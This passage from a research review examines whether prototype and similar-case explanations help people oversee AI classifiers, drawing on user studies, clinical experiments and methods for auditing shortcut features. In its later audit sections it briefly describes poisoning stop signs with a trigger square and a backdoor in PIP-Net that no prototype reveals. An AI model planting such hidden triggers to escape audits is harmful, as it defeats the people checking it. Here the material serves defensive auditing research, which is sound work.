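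It does not explain why the boxes also led people to reject more right answers, since an explanation that makes checking easier should reduce both kinds of mistake. The difference may come from the kind of evidence shown. People can tell from a path through a maze whether the AI is right, but a resemblance between two birds is not conclusive. They may also fail to see a resemblance only because the bird has turned its head, even when the AI is right.

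People could notice the warning in Chen and colleagues' experiment in a moment, as with the path through the wall, and they didn't need to know much about incomes or professions. In that experiment, the warning appeared only when the AI was wrong.

### Whether people look at the explanation

Participants in Chen and colleagues' study had to think aloud, and the researcher prompted anyone who fell silent. This may have made participants examine the similar cases more closely than they would at work.

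People often pay explanations little attention. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict whether university students would drop out, with advice from an AI that explained its answers by marking features. In one explanation, they hid an instruction to choose the wrong option, and 87% of the people shown that explanation missed the instruction. The AI agreed with the participant's first choice in all of these trials, and people generally spent a little over half as long on the advice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

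This is a problem for oversight, because people most need an explanation when they make the same mistake as the AI. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the similar cases helped people recover from 10 of 40 shared mistakes, and 7 of those recoveries followed the warning that the AI had been wrong about both similar cases. Someone who glances at the screen for a few seconds could miss that warning.

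However, getting people to read an explanation helps only if it contains something that distinguishes a wrong answer from a right one. Chen and colleagues' participants also thought aloud when they saw marked features, and they still followed the AI when it was wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 320 people in which written explanations appeared word by word to discourage skipping. People were no more accurate than with a prediction alone, and they followed the AI more, whether it was right or wrong.

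Examples can do better than marked features even when people don't think aloud. Participants in a study by Buçinca and colleagues worked silently and caught more errors when shown similar meals than when shown marked features.

### Whether knowledge of the subject protects people

The evidence on birds suggests that experts do not resist misleading examples, even though an experienced birdwatcher can compare a photograph with species that are not on the screen.

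Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied bird identification by people with different levels of expertise, and varied whether the AI's answers and explanations were correct. An example can be correct even when the answer is wrong, as when the AI mistakes a clay-coloured sparrow for a Brewer's sparrow and shows a real Brewer's sparrow. According to Casolin and colleagues' account of the results, such examples misled experts more than other participants.

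One possible reason is that an expert can recognise the bird in the example. After confirming that it is a Brewer's sparrow, the expert may feel that they have checked the AI's answer, although they have only checked the example's label. Casolin and colleagues also report that examples that contradicted the AI's answer were particularly deceptive. They suggest that people used the accuracy of the examples as a simple way to decide whether to trust the AI. This method fails when a wrong answer comes with well-chosen examples or a right answer comes with badly chosen ones.

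Casolin and colleagues found a comparable pattern. Similar photographs changed how people relied on the AI only among those who were at least as accurate as the AI when working alone. Compared with people who saw highlighted pixels, these participants accepted more correct advice but also gave up more of their own correct answers. The evidence is weak because both differences are significant only at the 10% level, and doing well on 12 photographs with a reference sheet is not the same as expertise.

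People with little knowledge of a subject might gain more from similar cases, particularly if the true answers are visible. In a study by Chen and colleagues, the five participants who had done worst alone improved from 43.8% to 52.5% accuracy with similar cases. But people selected for low scores tend to do better the next time anyway, and the AI's advice would have helped them even without the similar cases.

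Nguyen and colleagues repeated their experiment with 354 people and photographs from ImageNet, whose classes include many familiar animals and objects. The group with no explanation did best, with 81.6% of judgments correct, compared with 75.8% to 78.9% in the groups that saw similar photographs. The groups judged different classifiers, and the classifier without explanations may have made errors that were easier to spot. Still, the result is no evidence that examples help people who already know the classes.

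Studies of how people rate explanations can't settle the question. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) tested English-speaking participants on handwritten digits from an unfamiliar Indian script and found that expertise changed how they perceived example-based explanations. In Chen and colleagues' study, preferences were a poor guide to performance. Seven of the 11 participants who preferred marked features had done better with similar cases.

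### Foreseeing what an agent will do

People who oversee an AI agent may have to predict its failures, because there is little time to review a self-driving car's decision when the car is about to leave the road. *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny, Tucker and Shah, 2023) presents prototype explanations for agents trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards. The method, PW-Net, keeps the part of a trained agent that turns a scene into a vector, then chooses an action by comparing that vector with prototypes of situations that call for each action, such as braking or turning left. Its similarity score has the same form as ProtoPNet's.

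In one user study, people who saw prototypes chosen by hand were better at judging when to trust the agent, and did better at the task, than people who saw standard explanations or none. Choosing prototypes by hand is practical for driving scenes but not for a simulated robot with 17 motor controls.

*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, the 2026 study mentioned earlier, presents a method that selects prototypes automatically. In a car-racing simulation, the agent earned an average reward of 220.9 with these prototypes and 219.6 without them, so the explanations did not reduce performance. When the agent had to learn the prototypes while learning to drive, the reward fell to −10.2. Participants rated the automatically selected prototypes about as highly as hand-picked ones for acceleration and slightly lower for the other actions.

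In the user test in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, one group saw prototypes and another got no explanations, and both rated how safely a car would drive in 20 scenes. The car drove safely in ten scenes from the normal track and failed in the other ten, which contained new types of road and red obstacles. Both groups rated the normal scenes similarly. In the scenes where the car failed, the group that had seen prototypes gave lower safety ratings, while the other group tended to overestimate safety. The paper reports no significance test for these results.

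This success may be partly due to how participants used the prototypes. These prototypes described the agent's behaviour in general, so people could compare a new scene with the situations familiar to the agent and notice that it looked different. In bird identification, by contrast, the examples accompany one particular answer and seem to support it.

But every failure happened in an unfamiliar kind of scene, and the other group saw no pictures of normal driving. Ordinary photographs of the track might have helped just as much. To find out whether the prototypes themselves matter, researchers would have to show such photographs to a third group and include failures on the normal track, where nothing looks out of place.

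## Evidence from doctors using prototype and similar-case explanations

Researchers recommend prototype explanations most often for medicine. Bektaş and Gönen do so without giving results from doctors, but other researchers have tested explanations based on prototypes and similar past cases with medical staff, from students to a dermatologist with more than 25 years of experience.

Reports of these experiments tend not to distinguish between doctors liking the explanations, doctors doing better with the AI than without it, and the explanations themselves causing the improvement. Only two of the experiments below can show that the explanations helped, because only those two also tested doctors with the AI's answer and no explanation. Both are small, one with ultrasound clinicians and the other with radiologists.

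### What doctors think of the examples

In the *ProtoSSL* study of electrocardiograms, seven medical students judged explanations from two prototype models for 20 cases, without knowing which model had produced each explanation. ProtoSSL had learned its prototypes from unlabelled recordings, and the other model from recordings labelled with diagnoses. The students rated 91.4% of ProtoSSL's prototypes as good examples of the diagnosis, against 66.4% for the other model, and found 82.9% of its matches convincing, against 67.9%. Both differences have a p-value of 0.0156, the lowest possible with seven people, so every student must have rated ProtoSSL higher on both questions.

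The students preferred the explanations from ProtoSSL, the less accurate model. On the same collection of recordings, ProtoSSL scored 0.881 and the other model 0.900 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both models were right in all 20 cases, so the students never judged a match that supported a wrong diagnosis.

Experts, too, can value a tool for reasons largely unrelated to its accuracy. In *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*, Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues (2025) tested software that lets a radiologist outline a suspicious region on a lung scan, then searches a database and lists similar past cases with their diagnoses. A radiologist with more than ten years of experience called the results relevant to the diagnosis in 27 of 28 cases. Yet in eight of the 24 cases with disease, the top result matched none of the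 patterns the radiologist had outlined. The lower-ranked cases or the accompanying notes may have been useful, but the expert never read the scans without the software, so nobody knows whether it improved the diagnoses. Two radiologists in training found the results relevant in only 11 of the 28 readings where they had to use the software.

Radiologists often see the similarity that such software reports. In *Evaluation of retrieval accuracy and visual similarity in content-based image retrieval*, two radiologists compared each of 50 chest scans with the five scans a program had ranked most similar to it. They gave 81% of the top-ranked scans a similarity score of 4 or 5 out of 5, compared with 73% of the second-ranked and 65% of the third-ranked, so their judgments roughly followed the program's order. But the two often disagreed. Across all the retrieved scans, one gave a high score to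 76.4% and the other to 53.2%.

### Doctors who did better with the AI

The largest gain with a prototype network comes from a study of electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, asked eight medical professionals to sort 100 recordings into six categories, including seizures. The group included a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several specialties, but no EEG experts. Each did the task once alone and once with the AI, two weeks apart. The AI's screen showed one similar prototype recording and a bar chart with the probability of each category.

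Average accuracy rose from 47% without the AI to 71% with it, and all eight participants improved, by 11 to 39 percentage points. Practice can't explain most of the gain, because the three people who used the AI in the first session also did better with it, by 20 points. The five who used it in the second session gained 27 points on average.

The prototypes may still have contributed nothing to the gain, because the bar chart gave the AI's answer and nobody saw the chart without a prototype beside it. One participant wrote that "it is useful to have the probabilities". Another thought that the AI struggled most with finding comparable recordings. Barnett and colleagues conclude that the interpretable design helps people work with the AI, but their experiment supports only the claim that the whole system helps. Participants also agreed with one another more often when they used the AI, in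 62% of comparisons instead of 47%. This is partly because more of their answers were right, but they may also have shared the AI's mistakes. If so, a second doctor using the same system would be a weaker check than usual.

Studies of software that retrieves similar lung scans have the same problem, because the software also offers other help. In *Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System*, three novices diagnosed 50 scans and repeated the task two months later with the software. Their accuracy rose from 18% to 84%, 28% to 82% and 44% to 90%. However, the software included a textbook and let them narrow the list of diseases by facts such as whether the patient smoked.

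Trained radiologists gained much less. In *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system*, eight radiologists, half of them still in training, read 108 chest scans. Their accuracy was 34.7% without the software and 42.2% with it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.083). The clearer benefit was a 31.3% drop in reading time. This software, too, supplied a list of possible diagnoses.

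The two trainees in Böttcher and colleagues' study diagnosed the same 14 patients without the software and, six weeks later, with it. Together they were right in 10 of 28 readings the first time and 13 the second. One trainee accounted for the whole gain, and the other was right five times in each session. The paper's abstract gives a larger improvement, from 35.7% to 53.6%, but the higher figure comes from a different group of patients, where the trainees could choose whether to use the software. They had also scored 53.6% on those patients in an earlier session under the same rules.

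### Why similar images helped in one skin study and not in another

Two studies of skin lesions seem to contradict each other. The larger one, *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020), had 302 participants from 41 countries, including 169 certified dermatologists, 77 dermatologists in training and 38 general practitioners. They chose among seven diagnoses for each image, first alone and then with one form of support. Their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw the AI's probability for each diagnosis, but did not improve when they instead saw similar images with known diagnoses. They spent 16.5 seconds on each case with similar images and 4.6 seconds with probabilities, and they enlarged fewer of the images as the study went on.

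In *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*, Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues (2023) found that doctors diagnosed skin lesions much more accurately when they saw similar images. One dermatologist and eight residents each diagnosed 100 lesions without aid. A day later they saw the same images, rotated by 180 degrees, alongside the six most similar images from the public collection that Tschandl and colleagues had searched. Average accuracy rose from 62.2% to 84.9%.

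How each team chose the images probably explains much of the difference. Tschandl and colleagues displayed the four closest images for each of the seven diagnoses, 28 in all. Every diagnosis had the same number of images, so participants had to decide for themselves which images looked most like the lesion. Gassner and colleagues displayed the six closest images overall, each with an edge coloured by diagnosis. If five of the six edges had the colour for "mole", participants were in effect seeing a prediction of a mole.

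That implied prediction was right about 89% of the time. Seven of the nine participants ended up less accurate than they would have been by always choosing the most common colour. Much of their improvement could therefore have come from counting colours without comparing the lesions. To test this, Gassner and colleagues would have needed a group that saw only the most common diagnosis among the six images.

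Other differences between the studies may have contributed. Tschandl and colleagues showed small thumbnails on a website designed mainly for phones, and their test contained equal numbers of all seven diagnoses, whereas almost 80% of the lesions in the other study were moles. Their experiment also compared similar images alone with a prediction alone, so it can't show whether the images would have helped doctors who already had the AI's probabilities.

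### Adding prototypes to an answer doctors already have

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested the effect of an AI's answer separately from the effect of its explanation. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. They did this three times, at least a day apart, once alone, once with the AI's estimate, and once with both the estimate and its prototypes.

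The AI was a version of ProtoPNet that chose one of 13 age ranges, most about two weeks wide. Nicolson and colleagues removed its weaker connections so that four prototypes covered an average of 80% of the reasoning behind an estimate, up from 42%. The clinicians therefore saw a more complete explanation than most part-prototype networks give.

| | Alone | With the AI's estimate | With the estimate and prototypes |
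|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Clinician's estimate within the AI's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The AI's estimate clearly helped the clinicians (p = 0.008), but adding prototypes had no reliable further effect (p = 0.6). Based on the changes for the ten individuals, the 95% confidence interval for the average effect of adding prototypes runs from a reduction in error of about 4.5 days to an increase of about 1.7 days. The clinicians always saw the prototypes last, when they were viewing the images for the third time, so practice may account for some of the small improvement. Even with prototypes, their average error was larger than the AI's own error of 9.4 days.

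Individual results varied widely around the average. Six clinicians became more accurate with prototypes, two of them by 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, one by 4.6 days. One of those who improved most wrote that seeing which parts of the image the AI had used increased their trust and understanding. Another clinician, whose accuracy hardly changed, found the explanations "very confusing" because the marked areas often bore no relation to the image. A third clinician lost interest in the AI's predictions, stopped revealing them, and became less accurate by 4.4 days.

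Neither age nor clinical experience predicted who would benefit. Clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to have improved, but a hospital can't use opinions formed after the test to decide in advance who should see prototypes.

Nicolson and colleagues had expected explanations to increase trust, but their questionnaires showed no significant change, and most answers shifted slightly towards distrust. By the end of the study, participants were also less comfortable with the idea of using such algorithms in their own practice. One likely reason is that sonographers normally work out a fetus's age by measuring the head, so they don't usually check whether two patches of an image look alike. The task was new to them for the same reason, so the results are limited evidence about doctors doing familiar work.

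### What happened when the AI was wrong

Only one of these experiments both isolates the effect of prototypes and separates the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) gave six radiologists 36 images of lung nodules and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how likely each nodule was to be malignant. Four of the radiologists had over nine years of experience. The AI, Proto-Caps, bases its prediction on features that radiologists use, such as how round a nodule is and how sharp its edge is. It scores each feature and can show a prototype for it, so a user knows which feature of the nodule is supposed to match the prototype.

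The radiologists saw 12 nodules with only the AI's prediction, 12 with the prediction and feature scores, and 12 with the prediction, scores and prototypes. The prediction was wrong for half of the nodules in each set.

When the AI was right, the radiologists were most accurate with the full explanation. When it was wrong, they did about as well with the scores as with the prediction alone, but worse when they also saw prototypes. Their confidence in wrong predictions tended to rise as the explanation included more, while their confidence in right ones stayed about the same. This is consistent with confirmation bias.

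The evidence is weak, however, because each format was tested on different nodules. The result for prototypes on wrong predictions depends on six nodules, which may have been harder to judge. Showing each nodule in all three formats, to different radiologists, would have avoided this problem. The radiologists also worked from a single flat image, without the patient's history or the full three-dimensional scan, and Gallée and colleagues suspect this made them easier to influence. Nobody saw prototypes without scores, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of prototypes alone.

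Three of the six radiologists said that the prototypes helped them judge malignancy, and five said the scores did. One explained that the examples can draw attention to parts of a nodule that the radiologist missed at first. That could help, but if the AI is wrong, it could also direct attention to whatever supports the mistake.

In Nicolson and colleagues' study, clinicians who had prototypes failed to use a better AI estimate more often than they followed a worse one. This does not contradict the result with radiologists. The ultrasound AI was much more accurate than the clinicians, so they had few opportunities to follow it into a worse answer, whereas Gallée and colleagues made sure that half of the predictions were wrong. Nicolson and colleagues counted reliance as appropriate when a clinician moved towards an AI estimate that was closer to the truth than the clinician's own first estimate,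 or did not move towards one that was further away. By this measure, clinicians relied on the AI appropriately in 65.8% of cases without prototypes and 69.2% with them, which is not a significant difference.

Gassner and colleagues report that, across 900 readings, similar images led participants to correct 224 wrong diagnoses and abandon 20 right ones. In 12 of those 20 cases, the participant switched to the wrong diagnosis that most of the similar images supported. Most of the similar images supported a wrong diagnosis in only 90 to 100 readings. If participants had first been right in half of these, they gave up about a quarter of their right answers in such readings. The true share cannot be calculated because the paper does not report how often participants were first right in these readings.

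### Whether experience protects doctors

Tschandl and colleagues provide the best evidence on the role of experience, but only for AI outputs shown as probabilities. In a follow-up with 155 participants, they altered some of the outputs so that a random wrong diagnosis had the highest probability. The median participant's accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points with the unaltered outputs and fell by 6.3 points with the altered ones. With the altered outputs, every experience group, including people with more than ten years of practice, did worse than it had without the AI.

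In the main study, where the AI's outputs were genuine, the least experienced participants changed 26.0% of their first diagnoses after seeing the AI's probabilities, but the most experienced changed only 14.7%. Experts gained 13.4 points on cases where they had been unsure and did not improve on cases where they had been confident. Beginners tended to accept the AI's answer over their own even when they had been confident. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that experts who are sure of a diagnosis should ignore the AI. This would protect them from some of the AI's errors, but they would also miss its corrections when they were wrong.

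None of this shows whether similar images or prototypes would make doctors of any level more or less vulnerable, which Tschandl and colleagues describe as an open question. The studies that did use examples are too small to answer it. Gassner and colleagues tested one specialist, whose accuracy rose from 85% to 92%, and eight residents, whose average accuracy rose from 59% to 84%. Gallée and colleagues did not report results for senior and junior radiologists separately. Barnett and colleagues and Böttcher and colleagues did not separate results by whether the AI was right.

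Working conditions may matter as much as experience. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review that covers explanations of all kinds, links over-reliance and confirmation bias to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians find highly reassuring. The radiologists who judged the lung nodules could take as much time as they wanted, which hospital staff often cannot do.

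## Using prototypes to find and correct faults in a model

Auditing a whole model, unlike judging one diagnosis, involves checking whether each prototype is a sound reason for its class, changing the model where it is not, and measuring the result. Researchers have exposed real shortcuts this way and removed them from some networks.

### The steps of an audit

An audit of a part-prototype network has six steps:

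1. List the prototypes that have a weight in the last layer, with the class each one supports.
2. For each prototype, look at the five to ten training patches that match it best, together with the photographs they come from.
3. Flag every prototype that rests on the background or on an artefact, which is a trace of how people took, marked or stored the image, such as text in a corner.
4. Set the weights of the flagged prototypes to zero, or train the network to avoid them.
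5. Refit the last layer or retrain the network, using images in which the shortcut does not go with the class.
6. Test the network on images without the shortcut, and on images where the shortcut points to the wrong class.

The last step needs a separate set of images because an ordinary test set usually comes from the same source as the training set and contains the same shortcut. A faulty network can therefore score well on the ordinary test set, and correcting the network may lower its score slightly.

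### Colour charts on photographs of skin

In *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) followed most of these steps with a network that separates malignant skin lesions from benign ones. Half of the photographs of benign lesions in their collection show a colour chart, a coloured ellipse for calibrating the image. None of the photographs of malignant lesions do, so a chart in this collection always indicates a benign lesion, even though it has no medical relevance.

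The researchers used masks marking the position of every chart to flag 43 prototypes that overlapped with a chart in at least 20% of the places where they appeared. To confirm that the network relied on the charts, they pasted charts into photographs of malignant lesions. They then set the weights of the flagged prototypes to zero and tested the network again without retraining it. The table shows the share of correct answers.

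| Test photographs | Original network | Chart prototypes off |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| Benign, with a chart | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Benign, without a chart | 95.6% | 93.8% |
| Malignant | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant, with a chart pasted in | 9.1% | 65.7% |

For a photograph of a malignant lesion with a pasted chart, the original network gave 271.7 points to "benign" and 48.1 to "malignant". Switching off the chart prototypes reduced "benign" to 0.2 points and left "malignant" at 48.1, so the network's answer changed to "malignant". PIP-Net only adds up evidence, so switching off a prototype removes that prototype's points and nothing else.

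After the correction, the network wrongly called about 27 more benign lesions malignant among the 3,097 test photographs and caught about 8 more malignant ones. It still missed three in ten malignant lesions, because removing a shortcut does not teach a network anything new about skin. An auditor would have learned almost nothing from the overall accuracy, which was high before the correction and slightly lower afterwards.

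This experiment is better evidence that people can correct a known fault than that they can discover an unknown one. The researchers chose the collection because of its charts and used masks to find the relevant prototypes. They argue that a person could have picked out the same prototypes by hand, since only 119 had any weight. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

They did find a fault in a second network, which detects fractures in hip X-rays. Looking through its prototypes, they found that 20 of the 42 supporting "fracture" appeared only in one type of view. Staff take this view in the emergency room when a patient can't move, and such patients often have a broken hip. After the researchers switched off these prototypes, the network abstained on about half of the images with that view, giving zero points to both classes. Abstaining is safer than diagnosing a fracture from the type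 of view, but many of the patients most likely to have a fracture then get no answer from the network.

The prototypes also exposed mistakes in the data. One prototype for ankle fractures showed casts and splints, which are signs of follow-up visits that the hospital had meant to exclude. Another, for metal implants in the hand, matched an X-ray labeled "normal". An auditor can report such mistakes to whoever maintains the data, even if the network is never used.

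### Training a network to avoid a shortcut

Switching off prototypes is enough only if the remaining ones are useful. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues, 2023) shows that there may be none left. The researchers trained ProtoPNets on five bird species, with two prototypes per species, after adding a coloured square to the training photographs of three species. In one case, both prototypes for a species learned the square. When the researchers added a penalty to keep the two different, one learned the square and the other something irrelevant. The square alone identified the species, so training did not reward learning anything about the bird.

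Their method, ProtoPDebug, retrains the network after a person has judged its prototypes. For each prototype, the person sees the training images that match it best and marks any highlighted region that is a bad reason for the class. The person can also mark good regions. Training then adds two penalties:

- The forgetting penalty grows when a prototype responds to a region that the person rejected.
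- The remembering penalty grows when the prototypes of a class stop responding to regions that the person approved.

The person then judges the new prototypes, and the process repeats until nobody finds a fault. One judgment covers many images, because a blue square is a bad reason for a classification in any image. With a single marked example of each square, ProtoPDebug did as well on clean test photographs as a ProtoPNet trained on images without the squares. An earlier method, IAIA-BL, relies on people outlining the relevant area in individual images, and it did worse even with outlines for every training image.

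Bontempelli and colleagues then tried natural backgrounds, using the five species for which backgrounds misled the network most. In each round, ten new online workers judged whether highlighted patches covered part of the bird or only background, and a patch counted as background if 80% of them agreed.

| Round | Patches shown | Judged to be background |
|---|---|---|
| First | 97 | 19 |
| Second | 74 | 6 |
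| Third | 78 | 3 |

The workers agreed with one another 96% of the time and took about six seconds per image. The average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.69 out of 1. This score combines how many photographs of a species the network finds with how often it is right when it names that species. The share of each prototype's highlighted activity that fell on the bird rose by an average of 22 percentage points. The F1 gains varied by species, with two improving by 0.26 and another going from 0.51 to 0.52. The researchers had chosen the worst affected species, so an average species would probably gain less.

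New faults also appeared after the first correction. The network initially relied on branches to identify two species and on the sky to identify a third. After the workers rejected these backgrounds, it mostly avoided them but began to rely on the sea for another species. An auditor who inspected the prototypes only once would have missed this, so auditors have to inspect them again after every retraining.

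In a third experiment, the network had to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and the test images came from different collections than the training images. The F1 score rose from 0.26 to 0.54 over four rounds, but only to 0.40 without the remembering penalty. If the score gives both classes equal weight, as in the experiment with coloured squares, a network would get 0.26 by calling every image positive. The correction therefore improved a nearly useless network somewhat but did not make it good. The researchers judged the prototypes themselves and rejected only obvious faults, such as areas outside the body. They expect a medical expert to do better by marking which parts of the lungs matter.

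ProtoPDebug omits projection, one of ProtoPNet's safeguards, because projection pulled the prototypes towards the shortcuts. As a result, the pictures show only each prototype's closest matches.

### When the remaining prototypes take over

In *This looks more like that*, Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021) found that a shortcut can survive the removal of every prototype that seems to show it. They trained a ProtoPNet on five kinds of traffic sign and put a yellow square, like a sticky note, on every stop sign in the training set. None of the ten stop-sign prototypes clearly showed the square in the standard heatmaps, but two seemed to touch it. When the researchers removed prototypes singly and in pairs, removing these two together reduced accuracy most, which seemed to confirm that they responded to the square. The table shows how many stop signs the network recognised.

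| Stop signs tested | Original network | Two prototypes removed | Last layer refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the square | 100% | 21.6% | 88.8% |
| Without the square | 6.5% | 38.2% | 38.2% |

Refitting the last layer after removing the two prototypes gave new weights to the other eight, and the network again recognised most signs with the square. Refitting did not help it recognise more of the signs without the square, so the other prototypes must have carried traces of the square too. An auditor who stopped after removing the two prototypes would have wrongly believed that the network no longer depended on the square.

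An experiment with a second network, trained with the square on half of the stop signs, suggests the cause. In the standard heatmaps, two prototypes again appeared to respond to the square, but removing them did not make the network any better at recognising clean signs. The researchers then drew the heatmaps with PRP, their method for tracing a score back to the pixels, and found that all ten prototypes responded to the square to some degree.

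The same thing happened when they simulated sabotage by putting the square on 15% of the stop signs and labelling those signs as speed limits. The trained network recognised only 1.0% of the stop signs that carried a square. Removing the one prototype that visibly showed the square raised that figure to 6.5%, and refitting lowered it to 2.5%.

Gautam and colleagues conclude that cleaning the data is better. They used PRP heatmaps to sort the training images automatically into those with and without the square, so that a developer could delete the images with the square and retrain. The best sorting method in each setting was right for at least 98% of the images, but the weakest method's accuracy was close to chance when half of the signs carried the square. Sorting also can't help if every image of a class has the artefact, because deleting those images would leave no examples of that class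 to train on.

Switching off prototypes worked for the skin lesions for three reasons. Half of the benign photographs had no chart, so PIP-Net had to learn other evidence for them. The masks also caught prototypes that an auditor might have missed. Finally, the researchers did not refit the last layer on the faulty data, which would have rewarded the network for using any remaining trace of the charts. Nauta and colleagues suggest refitting as a next step and cite work in which a small set of images without the shortcut was enough to correct an ordinary network. An auditor who can get such a set should use it for the refit and keep other images for the final test.

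### Faults that the pictures do not show

An auditor can flag only faults that are visible in the prototype images. A model can, for instance, use JPEG compression as a shortcut while every prototype shows the right bird. An auditor who relies on boxes drawn from an enlarged grid may also reject sound prototypes because their boxes are in the wrong place.

What an auditor sees also depends on the viewing set, the images that supply each prototype's examples. Suppose a hospital buys the skin network without its training photographs and displays the prototypes using its own, none of which contains a colour chart. The 43 chart prototypes would then appear beside their best matches in those photographs, perhaps ordinary skin. The auditor would approve them, and the fault would appear only when someone submitted a photograph with a chart. Baniecki and Biecek cite research by Ramaswamy and colleagues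 showing that the choice of images strongly affects what a concept-based explanation seems to mean, and they report similar results for prototypes. They also show that an attacker can train PIP-Net to react to a hidden trigger without any prototype highlighting it. The auditor should therefore ask for the original training images and add images with every artefact that might occur in use.

Even when the picture of a prototype is accurate, it can be unclear whether the prototype is a fault. The most important fracture prototype in the hip network lies where the thigh bone meets the socket, usually a little above the break. Nauta and colleagues, who had help from a trauma surgeon, suggest that it may respond to signs of arthritis and bone loss. These become more common with age, as do fractures, so the prototype is a plausible clue to a fracture but doesn't show that there is one. Another prototype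 covers the break in some images and lies below it in others, and the researchers could not tell whether it was a shortcut. An auditor who switches off both prototypes might make the network less accurate, but keeping them might leave a network that mainly recognises old age.

### Too many prototypes, and prototypes that mix two things

The work grows with the number of prototypes. In the first round, the workers who judged bird backgrounds looked at 97 patches from ten prototypes. At the same rate, one person would need about 32 hours for a round on a ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes, and ProtoPDebug used ten people per round.

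PIP-Net is easier to audit. The four medical PIP-Nets that Nauta and colleagues trained each had between 29 and 119 prototypes with nonzero weight in the last layer. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) describes a PIP-Net for chest X-rays with 768 prototypes, but an auditor could skip any that have no weight there.

A short list may still contain few good prototypes. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) reports a PIP-Net for mammograms in which only 16 of 48 prototypes represented abnormalities that matter for the diagnosis, and those 16 covered only 10 categories. An auditor who switched off the rest would remove two-thirds of the prototypes, so it makes more sense to reject the network than to correct it.

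Some prototypes also mix a good reason with a bad one, so neither keeping nor deleting them is right. Elhadri and colleagues point out that methods based on human verdicts struggle with such prototypes. *Personalized Interpretability* offers a way to split them. The method, YoursProtoP, works on PIP-Net and has three steps:

1. It copies the prototype along with its weights, so that there are two identical versions.
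2. The user sorts some of the example patches into two groups, such as heads and throats.
3. Training adjusts only the two copies, one for each group, and leaves the rest of the network as it was.

The method then refits the weights of the two new prototypes. It can also suggest which prototypes to split by looking for those whose example patches form separate clusters in latent space. This saves the user from searching through hundreds of prototypes, but it can't flag a mixture that the network represents as one thing. The paper reports more consistent prototypes with no loss of accuracy. The method is meant to make prototypes easier to understand rather than to remove shortcuts, but an auditor could use it to separate a shortcut from a sound feature and then switch off only the shortcut.

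Another way to save time is to train a second model to predict how people would rate each prototype. Elhadri and colleagues describe a method by Li and colleagues that uses these predictions to reweight and replace prototypes before retraining the network. This method needs fewer human ratings, but the second model could repeat any mistake the raters made consistently.

Work on tools for medical staff continues. *GRAPE* (2026), for example, concerns interactive prototype explanations for medical images. In a conference abstract about an interface for PIP-Net's hip-fracture model, Geerdink (2025) writes that the network's practical effectiveness and fit with medical work remain unexplored.

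### Whether people find more faults with prototypes

Prototypes are probably more useful for audits than for single decisions. Auditing is easier, because most people can tell whether a patch shows a bird or a branch, but few can tell whether a matching wing rules out every other species. An auditor's verdict also applies to every future image, so an hour spent on one prototype can prevent many errors. Finally, the audit ends with a measurement, so if a persuasive picture misleads the auditor, a test on pasted colour charts can still reveal the mistake.

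Controlled studies have not yet confirmed this expectation. The online workers in the ProtoPDebug experiment corrected a network with their verdicts, but the experiment had no comparison group, and the workers knew exactly what to look for. Their high agreement shows that people can recognise background, but not that they would notice an unexpected shortcut or one on the bird itself. Participants in the *Personalized Interpretability* user study chose how to split inconsistent prototypes, but their task was to judge consistency, not to find shortcuts. In the experiments with colour charts and yellow squares, the researchers knew about the fault before they started. The hip X-rays are the best example of a discovery, but a single success doesn't show how often auditors miss such faults.

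A fair test would give auditors several networks, some with a planted shortcut, without telling them which. One group would see the prototypes, a second would see heatmaps from an ordinary classifier, and a third would spend the same amount of time looking through the training images. Researchers would count the shortcuts each group found and the sound features it rejected. The third group is essential because anyone who looks through enough photographs of benign lesions will notice the colour charts, even without prototypes.
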